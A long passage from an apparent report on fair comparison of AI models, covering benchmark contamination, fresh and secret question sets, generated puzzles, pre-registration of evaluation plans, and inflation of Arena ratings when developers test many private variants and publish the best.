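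A developer can also update a hosted model after its release. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a developer could in theory update a closed model with a new contest's problems before the model is tested. They reduce this risk by testing within hours or a few days of the contest.

A new contest can still contain problems similar to older ones. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for earlier versions of problems from two 2025 contests. They found similar versions of 8 of the 30 problems in the AIME, an American high-school contest, but only 1 of 30 from the university-run HMMT. Most of the matches were easier problems, and the researchers judged that they did not affect the overall results. Even so, the matches could change which of two models ranks higher when their scores are only a few points apart. An evaluator can run the same search before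 the test and report the score with and without the matches.

### Finding a window that is clean for both models

Suppose model A's training data ends in April and model B's in June, the same cutoffs as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A benchmark adds 40 tasks a month, and the evaluator tests both models at the end of October. The 240 tasks added from May onwards are clean for A, and the 160 added from July onwards are clean for B.

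Testing each model on all of its clean tasks can be unfair, because some models get easier tasks than others. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and both can solve 70% of the tasks from May and June and 50% of the later, harder ones. A would score 57% on its window and B would score 50% on its own, only because A's window includes the easier tasks from May and June.

Both models should therefore be tested on the 160 tasks dated after the later cutoff, on which each would score 50%. A's results from May and June can be reported separately. The first ArXivMath edition that is clean for both Astra and Fable 5.1 is August's, because MathArena skipped July.

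B still has a small advantage on the shared window because its knowledge is two months more recent. That is a real merit for a customer choosing a model today, but it distorts the comparison for a researcher asking whether B's developer has found a better training method.

A leaderboard that ranks all models together can use only tasks written after the latest training cutoff among them, so each new model shortens the window. Old models also drop out, and 63 of the 97 entries in SWE-rebench's February window have no score. The missing scores break the chain of comparisons between model generations, much as retiring models does on Arena. The best remedy is to keep running a few unchanged older models on each new window.

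MathArena estimates missing scores from results on retired benchmarks, using a method similar to that of Epoch AI's index. It puts o4-mini, the best model of May 2025, at 17.6% on the current questions, against 80.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol. A gap that large would remain even if the estimate were considerably wrong, but a three-point gap between two generations would not.

### Secret questions

The largest long-running test with private questions is *LLMEval-Fair*, from Fudan University (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Zhang and colleagues collected about 78,000 questions from Chinese university exams and expanded them to more than 220,000 by rewriting them in other formats. Each run draws 1,000 questions at random, about 100 from each of ten subjects. They tested nearly 60 models over 30 months, usually within a week of release and at least three times each. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to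 3.

The models' ranking stayed the same whether a run used a random sample of 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 questions, so two models can take different questions from a large bank and still be compared fairly. Scores rose over the period and levelled off at around 90 out of 100. Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro scored 93.7, GPT-5 87.9 and GPT-4o 82.5. Zhang and colleagues attribute the plateau to limits in how models store knowledge, but mistakes in the answer key or the grading could also hold scores down.

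The evidence that secrecy corrected the ranking is weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared six models' positions on the private test with their positions on C-Eval, a public Chinese benchmark, and found that 4 of the 15 pairs were in the opposite order. They blame contamination, saying that Claude Sonnet 4 and Doubao-1.5-Pro ranked two places higher on C-Eval and were the best at filling in missing parts of its questions. Their own counts don't support this explanation, because DeepSeek-V3 filled in more C-Eval blanks than Doubao did (136 to 117) but ranked two places lower on C-Eval than on the private test. Three of the six models were also within 1.5 points of one another on the private test, so chance could have reversed some pairs.

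The private questions may have been partly familiar to the models too. The models filled in an average of 82 blanks in these questions, compared with 109 on C-Eval and 85 on the English part of AGIEval, another public benchmark. Students or universities may have posted the original exams online.

Testing a closed model also means sending the questions to its developer's servers. LLMEval-Fair removes the answers first, but the developer still receives the questions. Three runs of one model expose up to 3,000 questions, so testing five OpenAI models would expose up to 15,000, about 7% of the bank. Using an AI judge also exposes questions, because it must be given each question and often the correct answer. If GPT-4o is the judge, questions put to other companies' models would also reach an OpenAI model.

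A model can practise on questions even without the answers, as in Wang and Heckel's method. A contract can forbid a developer to store the questions or train on them, but the evaluator can't see whether the developer complies. The evaluator can run open-weight models on its own computers, so repeated testing exposes a secret benchmark mainly to the developers of closed models.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro depended on reading the public tasks and running their tests. With a secret benchmark, readers have to trust the holder that the questions are clear and the answers right. Balunovic and colleagues add that holders can give some organisations access and not others, as happened with FrontierMath, and that private benchmarks are expensive. Humanity's Last Exam needed a prize pool of $500,000 to attract questions.

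### Questions generated for each run

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates its questions instead of storing them. One program creates puzzles of 44 types, from sorting lists to Sudoku, by choosing random values for each. Another finds all the correct solutions, so a model gets credit for any valid answer. Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models. On the hardest group of puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56%, Qwen2.5-72B 33% and Llama 3.3 70B 27%.

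Srivastava and colleagues calculate that there are more than 10¹⁵ possible puzzles of each type. If a model had trained on 10¹² of them, the chance that a new one matched any of these would be at most one in a thousand. This protects against memorised answers, but developers can still use the public generator to produce unlimited training puzzles with correct solutions. Srivastava and colleagues rightly regard learning a general method from such practice as a genuine ability. However, a model that has practised Sudoku may be no better at other reasoning, so the ranking can still be distorted if some models have practised more than others.

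The possible puzzles are also less varied than their number suggests. Many versions of the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, differ only in the letters that label the pegs, so the same method solves them all.

BeyondBench adjusts its puzzles to the length of answer a model can produce. For the Tower of Hanoi, a model limited to 32,000 tokens gets at most 8 disks, which take 255 moves. A model limited to 128,000 tokens could get 10 disks, which take 1,023 moves. This prevents failures caused by a short limit, but it can give a newer model harder puzzles than an older one. For a fair comparison, the evaluator should fix the puzzle sizes and the random seed so that all models get identical puzzles.

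BeyondBench leaves out much of what customers want from a model, including help with unclear requests, large software projects and questions about law or medicine, because a program can't easily generate such tasks and prove an answer correct. It suits narrow questions, such as whether a model can follow a long procedure without a mistake.

### Contests and live prompts

Contest organisers write and check new problems, which saves the evaluator most of the work. They also publish human results, which help evaluators compare difficulty between years. Balunovic and colleagues used the human results to show that many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 AIME than their 2025 results would predict.

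The main drawbacks of these tests are that they have few questions and that not every company takes part. Nature reports on a test of ten research-level mathematics problems in which OpenAI was the only large company to take part. A system from ETH Zurich solved six, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%. ETH built its system on existing chatbots, so the result compares whole systems more than models.

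Live prompts, like those on Arena, are plentiful, and there is no fixed test to memorise. But some prompts are repeated, and without an answer key the votes don't establish whether the preferred answer is correct.

### A small fresh test or a large public one?

Suppose an evaluator has two tests. One has 500 public tasks, an unknown number of which may have leaked to either model. The other has 57 fresh tasks, the same number as SWE-rebench's February window. Model A leads model B by 6 points on the public test but trails it by 4 on the fresh one.

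If one model succeeds and the other fails on 20% of the tasks, the standard error of the gap is roughly √(0.20/n), where n is the number of tasks. This gives 2 points for the public test and 5.9 for the fresh one, so the fresh result is compatible with anything from a 16-point lead for B to an 8-point lead for A. The public result alone would show that A is better.

The public result has a second source of error, because a leak may have shifted the gap by b points. Combining the two errors gives √(2² + b²), which equals the fresh test's error of 5.9 when b is about 5.6. The evaluator should prefer the public test if a larger shift is unlikely, and the fresh test if one is plausible. If a leaked task raises a model's chance of success by 35 points, as in the earlier example, one model would have to have seen about 80 more of the 500 tasks than the other to shift the gap by 5.6 points.

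Four months of new tasks would bring the fresh test's total to 228 and cut the standard error to 3 points. The public test would then be the better choice only if the leak had shifted the gap by less than about 2.2 points. Adding more public tasks from the same source would not help, because the leak would probably affect them too.

The evaluator should report both gaps and say that these results don't establish which model is better. If the decision can wait, testing both models on the next window's tasks is more useful than rerunning the same 57. Otherwise, price or speed is a sounder basis for choosing than a six-point lead that a leak could explain.

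### Retiring and publishing used questions

Publishing old questions lets outsiders check them, and it also ends their use as a clean test. An evaluator can get both benefits by following a few rules:

1. Set the retirement date before the first test, as MathArena does with its three-month limit. Retire a set early if its questions leak or the best models approach the ceiling.

2. Keep a record of which private questions went to which company's servers, including the judge's. Don't use those questions again for that company's later models.

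3. Before retiring a set, run several of the same models on both the old set and its replacement. Their results link the two.

4. Keep the old scores, with the dates of the tests. Vals AI, a testing company, has archived SWE-bench Verified but still shows results for 88 models. Mark any score added after publication as potentially contaminated.

5. Publish the questions, answers, grading software and models' responses together, so that outsiders can find faults and recalculate the scores. SWE-rebench releases its tasks in monthly sets, and Andriushchenko (2026), in *SWE-rebench leaderboard*, lists 860 of them.

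6. Publish only what has been retired. Zhang and colleagues have released LLMEval-Fair's entire bank of questions. That allows others to check their study, but models trained since then may have seen any of the questions, so a fair test of those models needs new ones.

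## Fixing the comparison before seeing results

Even when the questions are new or secret, a developer can see the scores and then choose which ones to publish. Pre-registration limits that choice. Before seeing any results, the people running a comparison publicly record which models they will test, how they will test them and which results they will report. Readers can later check the published results against the plan.

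### Choosing benchmarks after the results

Suppose two equally good models meet on 20 benchmarks, and each benchmark is a coin toss with no ties. Model A's developer wants a launch table of eight benchmarks with A ahead on all of them. It can publish one whenever A wins at least eight of the 20, which has a probability of

1 − [C(20,0) + C(20,1) + … + C(20,7)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.87

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k benchmarks out of 20. About 74% of the time each model wins at least eight, so both developers can publish a clean sweep from the same results. If A's developer had to name its eight benchmarks beforehand, A would win them all only once in 256 attempts.

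Selection also exaggerates the size of the lead. If the gap on each benchmark is due only to chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points, A's best eight results will show an average lead of about 2.8 points, even though every score in the table is accurate.

Developers have many benchmarks to choose from. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed 39 model releases by six companies over a year and found 26 different public benchmarks among their coding results. Selective reporting can make even a bad method look good. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) tested a deliberately bad way of classifying data recorded over time, which threw away the first quarter of every series. This method beat the standard one on all 20 datasets that the researchers chose to report, though results on the full archive confirmed that it was a bad idea. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) found that selection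 could still distort results significantly as the number of reported datasets grew.

It is less clear how much frontier developers do this. Ho and colleagues estimated models' capabilities twice, once from nine benchmarks that developers were thought to optimise for and once from ten that they were not thought to optimise for. They then compared the difference with the differences between random groups of benchmarks. They found no statistically significant sign of optimisation or strategic reporting, though a test with so few benchmarks could miss a moderate bias. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra also included benchmarks on which Astra trailed.

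A developer may have a good reason to leave out a benchmark score. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out without scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two benchmarks close to saturation. It adds that developers may omit a benchmark because of its cost or for strategic reasons. Readers can't tell which reason applies unless the developer stated it before running the test.

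### What a plan should contain

Choosing the measure can matter as much as choosing the benchmark. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from earlier work on how widely people share social-media posts. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least 10 re-posts can be almost 100% accurate, because few posts do, while a model that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could report only the first and call it a success.

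The sample plan below compares model A, which is already available, with model B, which company B has not yet released.

| Item | What the evaluator commits to |
|---|---|
| Models | A: the dated version on sale on 1 March 2027. B: the first general-purpose model that company B offers to all paying customers after that date, excluding versions labelled "mini" or "lite". |
| Main benchmark | Version 2.1 of a programming benchmark with 400 private tasks. |
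| Other benchmarks | Version 1.3 of a mathematics benchmark and version 4.0 of a legal one, both reported as secondary results. |
| Harness | Version 3.0 of the evaluator's harness, with the same prompts and tools for both models and no internet access. |
| Effort and spending | Each model's highest effort setting, with limits of $5 and two hours per attempt. |
| Runs | Three attempts per task. The score is the average over all attempts. |
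| Grading | An attempt passes only if it passes every hidden test. |
| Exclusions | Rerun an attempt once after a server error. Count refusals and timeouts as failures. Remove a faulty task for both models, on the decision of two engineers who don't know which model passed it. |
| Main comparison | B's score minus A's on the programming benchmark. Report a lead only if the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. |
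| Publication | Publish all scores within 14 days of the last run, whatever they show. |
| Changes | Record every change in a public, dated log. |

The plan has one main comparison because each additional one is another chance for a model to appear better by luck. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5% false-positive rate on each, two equal models would appear to differ on at least one benchmark 64% of the time.

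The evaluator also has to set the number of tasks in advance, or they could keep adding tasks until the preferred model was ahead. If the two models get different pass/fail results on 20% of the 400 tasks, the standard error of the gap between their pass rates is about 2.2 points, so only a lead of about 4.4 points or more would count. An evaluator who expects a smaller gap needs to plan for more tasks from the start.

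The rule for choosing model B follows *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026), which recommends criteria precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies. Such a rule also prevents the evaluator from testing several variants and picking one afterwards.

### The evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have registered trials for long enough that we can compare results from before and after the practice began. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none was registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 trials published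 from 2000 onwards were registered before publication, and only 2 (8%) found one.

Free choice of outcomes could explain much of the difference. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If none of those 12 were among the 2 with a positive main result, 14 of the 25 could have reported a success if free to choose their outcome. That would be 56%, almost the same as the earlier 57%.

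Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the decline. Tougher comparisons were unlikely to be the cause, since 60% of earlier trials and 64% of later ones used a placebo. Industry support was common among the later trials and should have made positive results more likely. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less room to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin therefore do not claim that registration caused the decline.

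The dates are another reason for caution. The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, according to *Update on the clinical trial landscape* (Gresham, Meinert and colleagues, 2022). Kaplan and Irvin's list shows that 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then, so they must have registered after the work had begun. Registration could still have discouraged researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't have shaped these trials' original designs.

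Registration also spread slowly. *Registration of published randomized trials*, which combined 19 studies covering 5,144 trials, estimated that the share of trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015.

### From language research to frontier models

In *Preregistering NLP Research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) proposed pre-registration for research on language technology. They found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned it. They drew up questions for researchers to answer beforehand, covering hypotheses, data, settings and analysis. They also recommended registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results.

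Hofman and colleagues adapted the idea to predictive models by creating a two-part form. Before training, researchers define the problem, the data and the measure of success. After training, but before the final test, they describe the finished model, say whether they have already used the test data, and report any changes to the plan. Six PhD students tried the form. When asked what they would do about a disappointing test result, three described steps that involved going back to the test data, which would make the final score unreliable unless they disclosed it. Six students are too few to estimate how common this is, but their answers show that people can fill in the form without understanding its purpose.

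Proposals to pre-register AI evaluations have since multiplied. In *PREP-Eval v1.0*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose writing a time-stamped plan before collecting data and explaining every departure from it in the final report. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, include pre-registration in a framework for reporting results. *PRML*, a funding appeal by the maker of a tool for recording plans, reports that the pre-registration field in Evaluation Cards was empty for all 635 benchmarks covered. However, the cards draw on published documents, so they could miss plans registered elsewhere.

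Registered tests of frontier models are rare, and no major developer appears to have publicly registered the comparisons in a launch table before running them. The clearest case comes from Thomas and colleagues, who asked whether researchers could get a false finding from a language model by trying different prompts and settings. In one task, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, though almost certainly none were. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower in about half the pairs, so choosing it in 53% or more counted as a false finding.

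On 25 March 2026, Thomas and colleagues registered 11 combinations of prompts and settings, the thresholds, and a rule for choosing the next model. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven combinations had produced a false finding on the previous model, and six of them did not do so on Grok.

Luck may account for much of this. If a model answered the diary questions by tossing a coin, it would score 53% or higher about 31% of the time, so about 69% of false findings would disappear on a second attempt. Across all the models tested, 73% disappeared on that task. Registration would still be useful, because it stops a researcher from reporting only the lucky attempt.

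First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics, moved towards fixed rules after a looser first round. In February 2026 its organisers published ten problems and gave anyone a week to try them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the company's attempt as "a fast sprint". Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI disclosed all this and withdrew its initial view that its proof of the second problem was probably correct.

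For the next round, the organisers ran the tests themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, report that they announced the round on 14 March and allowed only models publicly available by 28 May. Each system had one uninterrupted run of up to 24 hours, and entrants had to let the organisers publish all the output, logs and code. The organisers also report that one system produced no solution to one problem because of a technical fault. The rules didn't limit spending, so the results don't show which system would do best on an equal budget.

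### Proving when a plan was written

A developer may not want competitors to see its plan, and an evaluator can't publish questions that must stay secret. A cryptographic commitment lets them fix a text without revealing it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) gives its two essential properties: the commitment reveals nothing about the text, and nobody can later open it to show a different one. A simple version works like this:

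1. Write the plan in a file and add a long random string.
2. Run the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns it into a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing even one letter of the file gives a completely different fingerprint.
3. Publish the fingerprint and have an independent service timestamp it.
4. Publish the file with the results. Anyone can then calculate its fingerprint and check that it matches.

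The random string prevents competitors from guessing the list. There are only 125,970 ways to choose eight benchmarks out of 20, so without the string a competitor could calculate the fingerprint of every possible list and find the match almost instantly.

A research plan needs a timestamp from someone other than the researchers to show that it came before the results. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives a fingerprint of its plan, which was frozen on 26 October 2026, but acknowledges that only the researchers' private repository records the time. Readers can use the fingerprint to check that a copy of the plan is genuine, but they have to trust the researchers that the plan came before the results.

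A commitment also doesn't show that anyone followed the plan. PRML, which combines a fingerprint with an independent timestamp, can't yet link a plan to evidence from the run in a standard way, according to its maker. A dishonest developer could also commit to several plans and reveal only the one that suited the results. A public register could prevent this by listing every commitment under the developer's name and setting a date by which the developer must reveal them all.

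An evaluator can commit to a secret question set and its answer key in the same way. This would show that nobody changed the questions after seeing how the models did, but it wouldn't show that the questions stayed secret or that the answers were right. Scientific American reported that First Proof's organisers did something similar in February, when they posted encrypted solutions that were due to be decrypted on the 13th.

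### Forecasting the new model's score

Before a new model is released, an evaluator can also record a forecast range for its score, based on earlier models. A score far outside that range is a reason to check for leaks or a change of harness before announcing a breakthrough. A score within it suggests that the model continues the existing trend.

Epoch AI's formula can give such a forecast. Suppose the best current model has a capability of 2.65 and the best models improve by 0.55 a year. A model released six months later should have a capability of about 2.93. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 4, it should score 43%. But if its capability turned out to be 0.2 higher or lower, the score would be 62% or 25%.

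A forecast can also use the model's score on a different benchmark. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) predicted models' scores on the science benchmark GPQA from their scores on a programming benchmark. To test the method, the researchers predicted each laboratory's GPQA scores with a formula fitted only to other laboratories' models. All 34 models were already available, so the test doesn't show how well the formula would predict a later model's score.

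*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted the scores of 27 models, using for each one only data from earlier releases and one, five or ten of the model's own scores. Those few scores improved the predictions more than adding further old models did. This was also a test on past releases, so nobody recorded the forecasts in advance. An evaluator could register one forecast before a model's release and another after running the first few benchmarks, before running the rest.

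### Objections and amendments

Evaluators can reuse most of a pre-registered plan from one model to the next, because most of it concerns the harness, grading and exclusions. Developers may say that releases come too quickly for pre-registration, but frequent releases shorten the wait for an eligible model. Thomas and colleagues calculated that somebody who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next one. In van Miltenburg and colleagues' experience, pre-registration adds little work to a project.

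Unforeseen bugs are a stronger objection, since following a plan exactly could mean publishing scores that everyone knows are wrong. Van Miltenburg and colleagues allow changes if the final report states and explains them. The original plan should stay on record. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts before testing Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and does not allow edits to the locked file even to fix a flaw. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) keeps a timestamped ledger of every change made after its plan was frozen.

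A useful log entry says what went wrong, who had already seen which results, and how the change affects each model. For the sample plan, one might read:

> 12 March 2027, 14:20 UTC. The harness cut off answers at 32,000 tokens by mistake. This affected 9 of B's first 60 tasks and 2 of A's. Two staff members had seen B's scores on these tasks. The evaluator has removed the limit and will rerun all 60 tasks for both models. The report will give the scores before and after the change.

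Rerunning only B's nine affected tasks would be unfair because A's two failures would still count. Publishing both sets of scores lets readers see whether the repair changed the ranking.

Evaluators can still run unplanned analyses after fixing a plan, though some researchers worry that a fixed plan discourages exploration. Van Miltenburg and colleagues quote the statisticians Gelman and Loken, who wrote that they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses ahead of time. An evaluator who notices that B is unusually good at repairing old software can report that finding, labelled as exploratory, and then register a new test of it on different tasks.

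The hardest problem is a plan written after private testing. A developer sees benchmark scores throughout training, so it could register the eight benchmarks on which its model already leads and then rerun them for the record. A timestamp would show only that the plan came before the official run. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) states that "Preregistration is a claim about ordering". The paper discloses which data the researchers had seen before registering and leaves all 99 results for two pairs of models out of its headline figures. A developer that has already tested its model on every benchmark in the plan could also disclose this, but excluding those benchmarks would leave it with nothing to report.

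A developer could instead commit to a comparison on questions that don't exist yet, such as the next edition of a monthly benchmark like ArXivMath. Thomas and colleagues' plan was credible because the model was not yet available. Here the model could be finished and thoroughly tested, but its developer still couldn't know how it would do on questions nobody had written. Each edition has only about 50 questions, so the developer would need to commit to several editions to measure a small lead.

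## Testing several versions before release and publishing one

A developer that commits to a comparison in advance may still choose which version of its model to enter. The last stages of training usually leave a company with several candidates, each a little better than the others at something. When a developer tests N variants and publishes only the highest result, researchers call it best-of-N selection. The winning variant may have been lucky, better at the test, or both. Only a real advantage remains when somebody tests the variant again.

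### Luck among identical variants

Suppose a developer enters 50 identical copies of a model on Arena, and each gets n votes against evenly matched opponents. The standard error of each rating, in points, is about

347 / √n

or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The copies' ratings will scatter around the true one, and on average the highest of the 50 will be 2.25 standard errors above it. The developer can therefore expect to publish a rating about 14 points too high.

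| Identical variants tested | Expected excess with 1,000 votes each | Expected excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 20 | 21 points | 12 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

LMArena and its critics give similar estimates of how much a score is inflated by testing several versions and publishing the best. LMArena estimated an excess of around 11 points for 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* calculates 17.7 points, but its formula, √(2 ln N) standard errors, overstates the average for 50 variants, which is about 14 points. Ties may explain why LMArena's figure is lower still. If a third of the votes are ties that count as half a win each, the results vary less and the expected excess falls to about 12 points.

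Testing even a few variants matters when the top models have close ratings. The highest-scoring of five identical variants would be rated 7 points too high, equal to the gap between Arena's top two models in late November 2026.

LMArena argues that the excess soon fades because new votes keep coming in. Suppose a rating is 14 points too high after 3,000 votes, and LMArena pools those votes with the new ones. The excess falls to 7 points after 3,000 new votes and to 3.5 after 9,000 new votes. The argument is correct, but developers announce their ratings at launch, when the excess is largest. LMArena could remove the excess at once by counting only votes cast after the developer chose which version to publish, though the rating would be less precise until enough of them came in.

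On a benchmark with fixed questions, the excess from picking the best score remains until somebody reruns the test. Repeated runs of GPQA Diamond on one model have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the best of ten identical variants would score about 2.3 points too high on average. The developer can avoid this by running the chosen variant again and publishing only the second score.

Leaderboards have a similar problem even if every developer enters only one model, because the model in first place is more likely than the others to have been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this the winner's curse. Keeping the questions private doesn't prevent this, since the cause is sampling noise. The paper proposes that leaderboards publish adjusted scores and the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, and use those ranges to group models into tiers.

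### Real differences between variants

Variants usually differ in their training data or settings, so some really are better than others. The next table again assumes 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The first column gives the standard deviation of their true ratings, and the others show how far the winner's published rating is expected to exceed the average variant's true rating.

| Spread of true ratings | Total gain | Real difference | Luck |
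|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 14 points | 0 points | 14 points |
| 5 points | 18 points | 7 points | 11 points |
| 10 points | 27 points | 19 points | 8 points |
| 20 points | 47 points | 43 points | 4 points |

When the variants differ more in quality, the developer gains more by publishing only the best one, and luck accounts for a smaller share of the gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counts the whole gain as selection bias and points out that more votes never remove the part due to real differences between variants. Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that this part isn't a problem, because "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job".

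Arena is right about customers choosing between released models. A variant whose true rating is 43 points above the average would win 56% of its votes against an average variant, and the customer gets the better variant.

The argument is weaker when people use the ratings to compare developers. Suppose company A's variants average 1200 and company B's average 1210, with a spread of 20 points in each group. If A tests 20 variants and B tests one, A's published rating should be about 1239, against 1210 for B. About 36 of the 39 points above A's average are real, so A's released model is probably the one voters prefer. But B had the better group of models, and would have finished 10 points ahead if it had also tested 20.

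The chosen variant may also be better suited to the test than to other work. Suppose variants differ in accuracy and style, and style accounts for three-quarters of the variance in their true Arena ratings. If the spread is 20 points, the winner of 50 gains about 43 real points, 32 from style and 11 from accuracy. The full 43-point gain would also appear in fresh votes, because the new voters like the same style.

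### Finding the private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* has 13 authors. Eight worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, or at its research arm, and the other five came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI. The authors disclose Cohere's involvement with Arena and say the study grew out of that experience. In November 2024 they asked Arena why Cohere's model Aya Expanse appeared in so few battles, and learned in the discussions that some developers were testing several variants privately. Cohere would benefit if Arena changed its rules, so readers have reason to check how the paper reached each of its numbers.

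The study combined data on two million battles with records of 243 models from 42 developers. Arena removes private variants from the data it publishes, so the researchers had to look for them on the site. Between January and March 2025 they collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the questions should not have affected the ratings.

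The researchers attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Cohere had four, which the researchers entered for their own experiments, and no other company had more than two. They found none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images, for a total of 43.

These counts are approximate because they rely on the models' replies about their own identity. One anonymous model's replies identified it as Llama Nemotron, which Nvidia built on Meta's Llama, so a model identified as Llama need not come from Meta. Seven of the 27 variants counted as Meta's, labelled unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, were identified from one to four replies each. Meta was also preparing Llama 4 during this period, so it had more reason than usual to test.

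The method could also miss variants. The researchers couldn't identify the developers of 14 private models. They found six from Cohere, including those on the image leaderboard, while LMArena counted nine over a slightly longer period. LMArena did not dispute the figure for Meta in its reply.

LMArena disputes that large companies got special treatment. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that Cohere had tested two to three times as many such models as OpenAI or xAI. But in the same reply it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer could test multiple variants. The option to test before release was therefore public, but the policy had not made clear that a developer could enter many variants at once, so a small laboratory could easily have missed the opportunity.

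### How large was the gain?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* uses a simulation to estimate the rating gain from testing several variants and publishing the best one. It gives the variants true ratings scattered around 1200, simulates their battles and records the highest rating. In the May 2025 version, a summary gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text and an appendix give about 50 points for 20 variants.

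These two results can't both come from the same simulation, since testing more variants can't lower the expected maximum. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* for the NeurIPS 2025 conference gives no figure, and neither do the conference slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues. Arena's *Feedback on Figure 7* responds to another version of the claim, 100 points for 20 variants, so the 100 may be left over from a draft. Based on the appendix, 50 points for 20 variants is the better-supported result.

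Even that figure depends mainly on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. A 50-point gain from 20 variants requires a spread of about 26 points in their true ratings. With a spread of 10, the gain would be only about 22. LMArena calls the assumed spread arbitrary and is right that the simulation can't show how much Meta gained. LMArena also objected that the simulation didn't use a Bradley–Terry model, but the May version describes a simulation that does.

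The researchers also ran two small experiments on the real site. In March 2025 they entered two copies of Aya Vision 8B, a model that handles images and text, without telling Arena that they were identical. One received a rating of 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap and complained that the researchers had left the intervals out, though the May version of the paper includes them. The intervals extend about 20 points either way, so two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time.

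The gap therefore doesn't indicate a fault in Arena's ratings. But, as the experiment was meant to show, a developer that published only the better copy would have gained 8 or 9 points over the pair's average without improving the model.

The second experiment used two variants of Aya Vision 32B. Both were finalists for release, and each did slightly better on some of Cohere's benchmarks. Their ratings were 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so a real difference is likely even though these confidence intervals also overlap slightly. That difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 72 points. One pair is too little evidence to settle how much variants usually differ.

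LMArena's 11-point figure and its critics' 50-point figure mostly measure different things. LMArena's figure covers the luck in picking the top scorer among identical variants, while the critics' figure also includes real differences between variants, whose size the critics assumed. LMArena makes a strong case that luck adds little and that its effect fades, but a weaker one about the gain from choosing among variants that really differ. It says any sizeable gain has to come from "substantial model improvements", which is true only if pleasing Arena's voters always counts as an improvement.

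In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) complained that Arena's first responses had avoided the question of choosing among results. He asked for a note beside each leading model giving the number of variants tested and the scores of the unreleased ones.

Such a note would let readers estimate how much of the winner's lead is luck, which they can't do from the winning rating alone. Suppose a developer tested 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, and their published ratings had a standard deviation of 12 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so the true ratings have a standard deviation of about √(12² − 6.3²), or 10 points. The winner should be about 24 points above the average, of which 17 reflect real differences between the variants and 7 are luck.

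### Prompts as training data

Private testing also gives a developer data. Arena has to send users' prompts to the model, and under its current policy it shares conversation data from tests of unreleased models. In the experiments for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, entering three variants instead of one raised the share of prompts that Cohere collected from 5.9% to 19.4%.

The paper estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of its statistics, not the 8.8% the critics had given. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The critics' figure covers only fully open-source models, which the paper's May version puts at 8.9%. Adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

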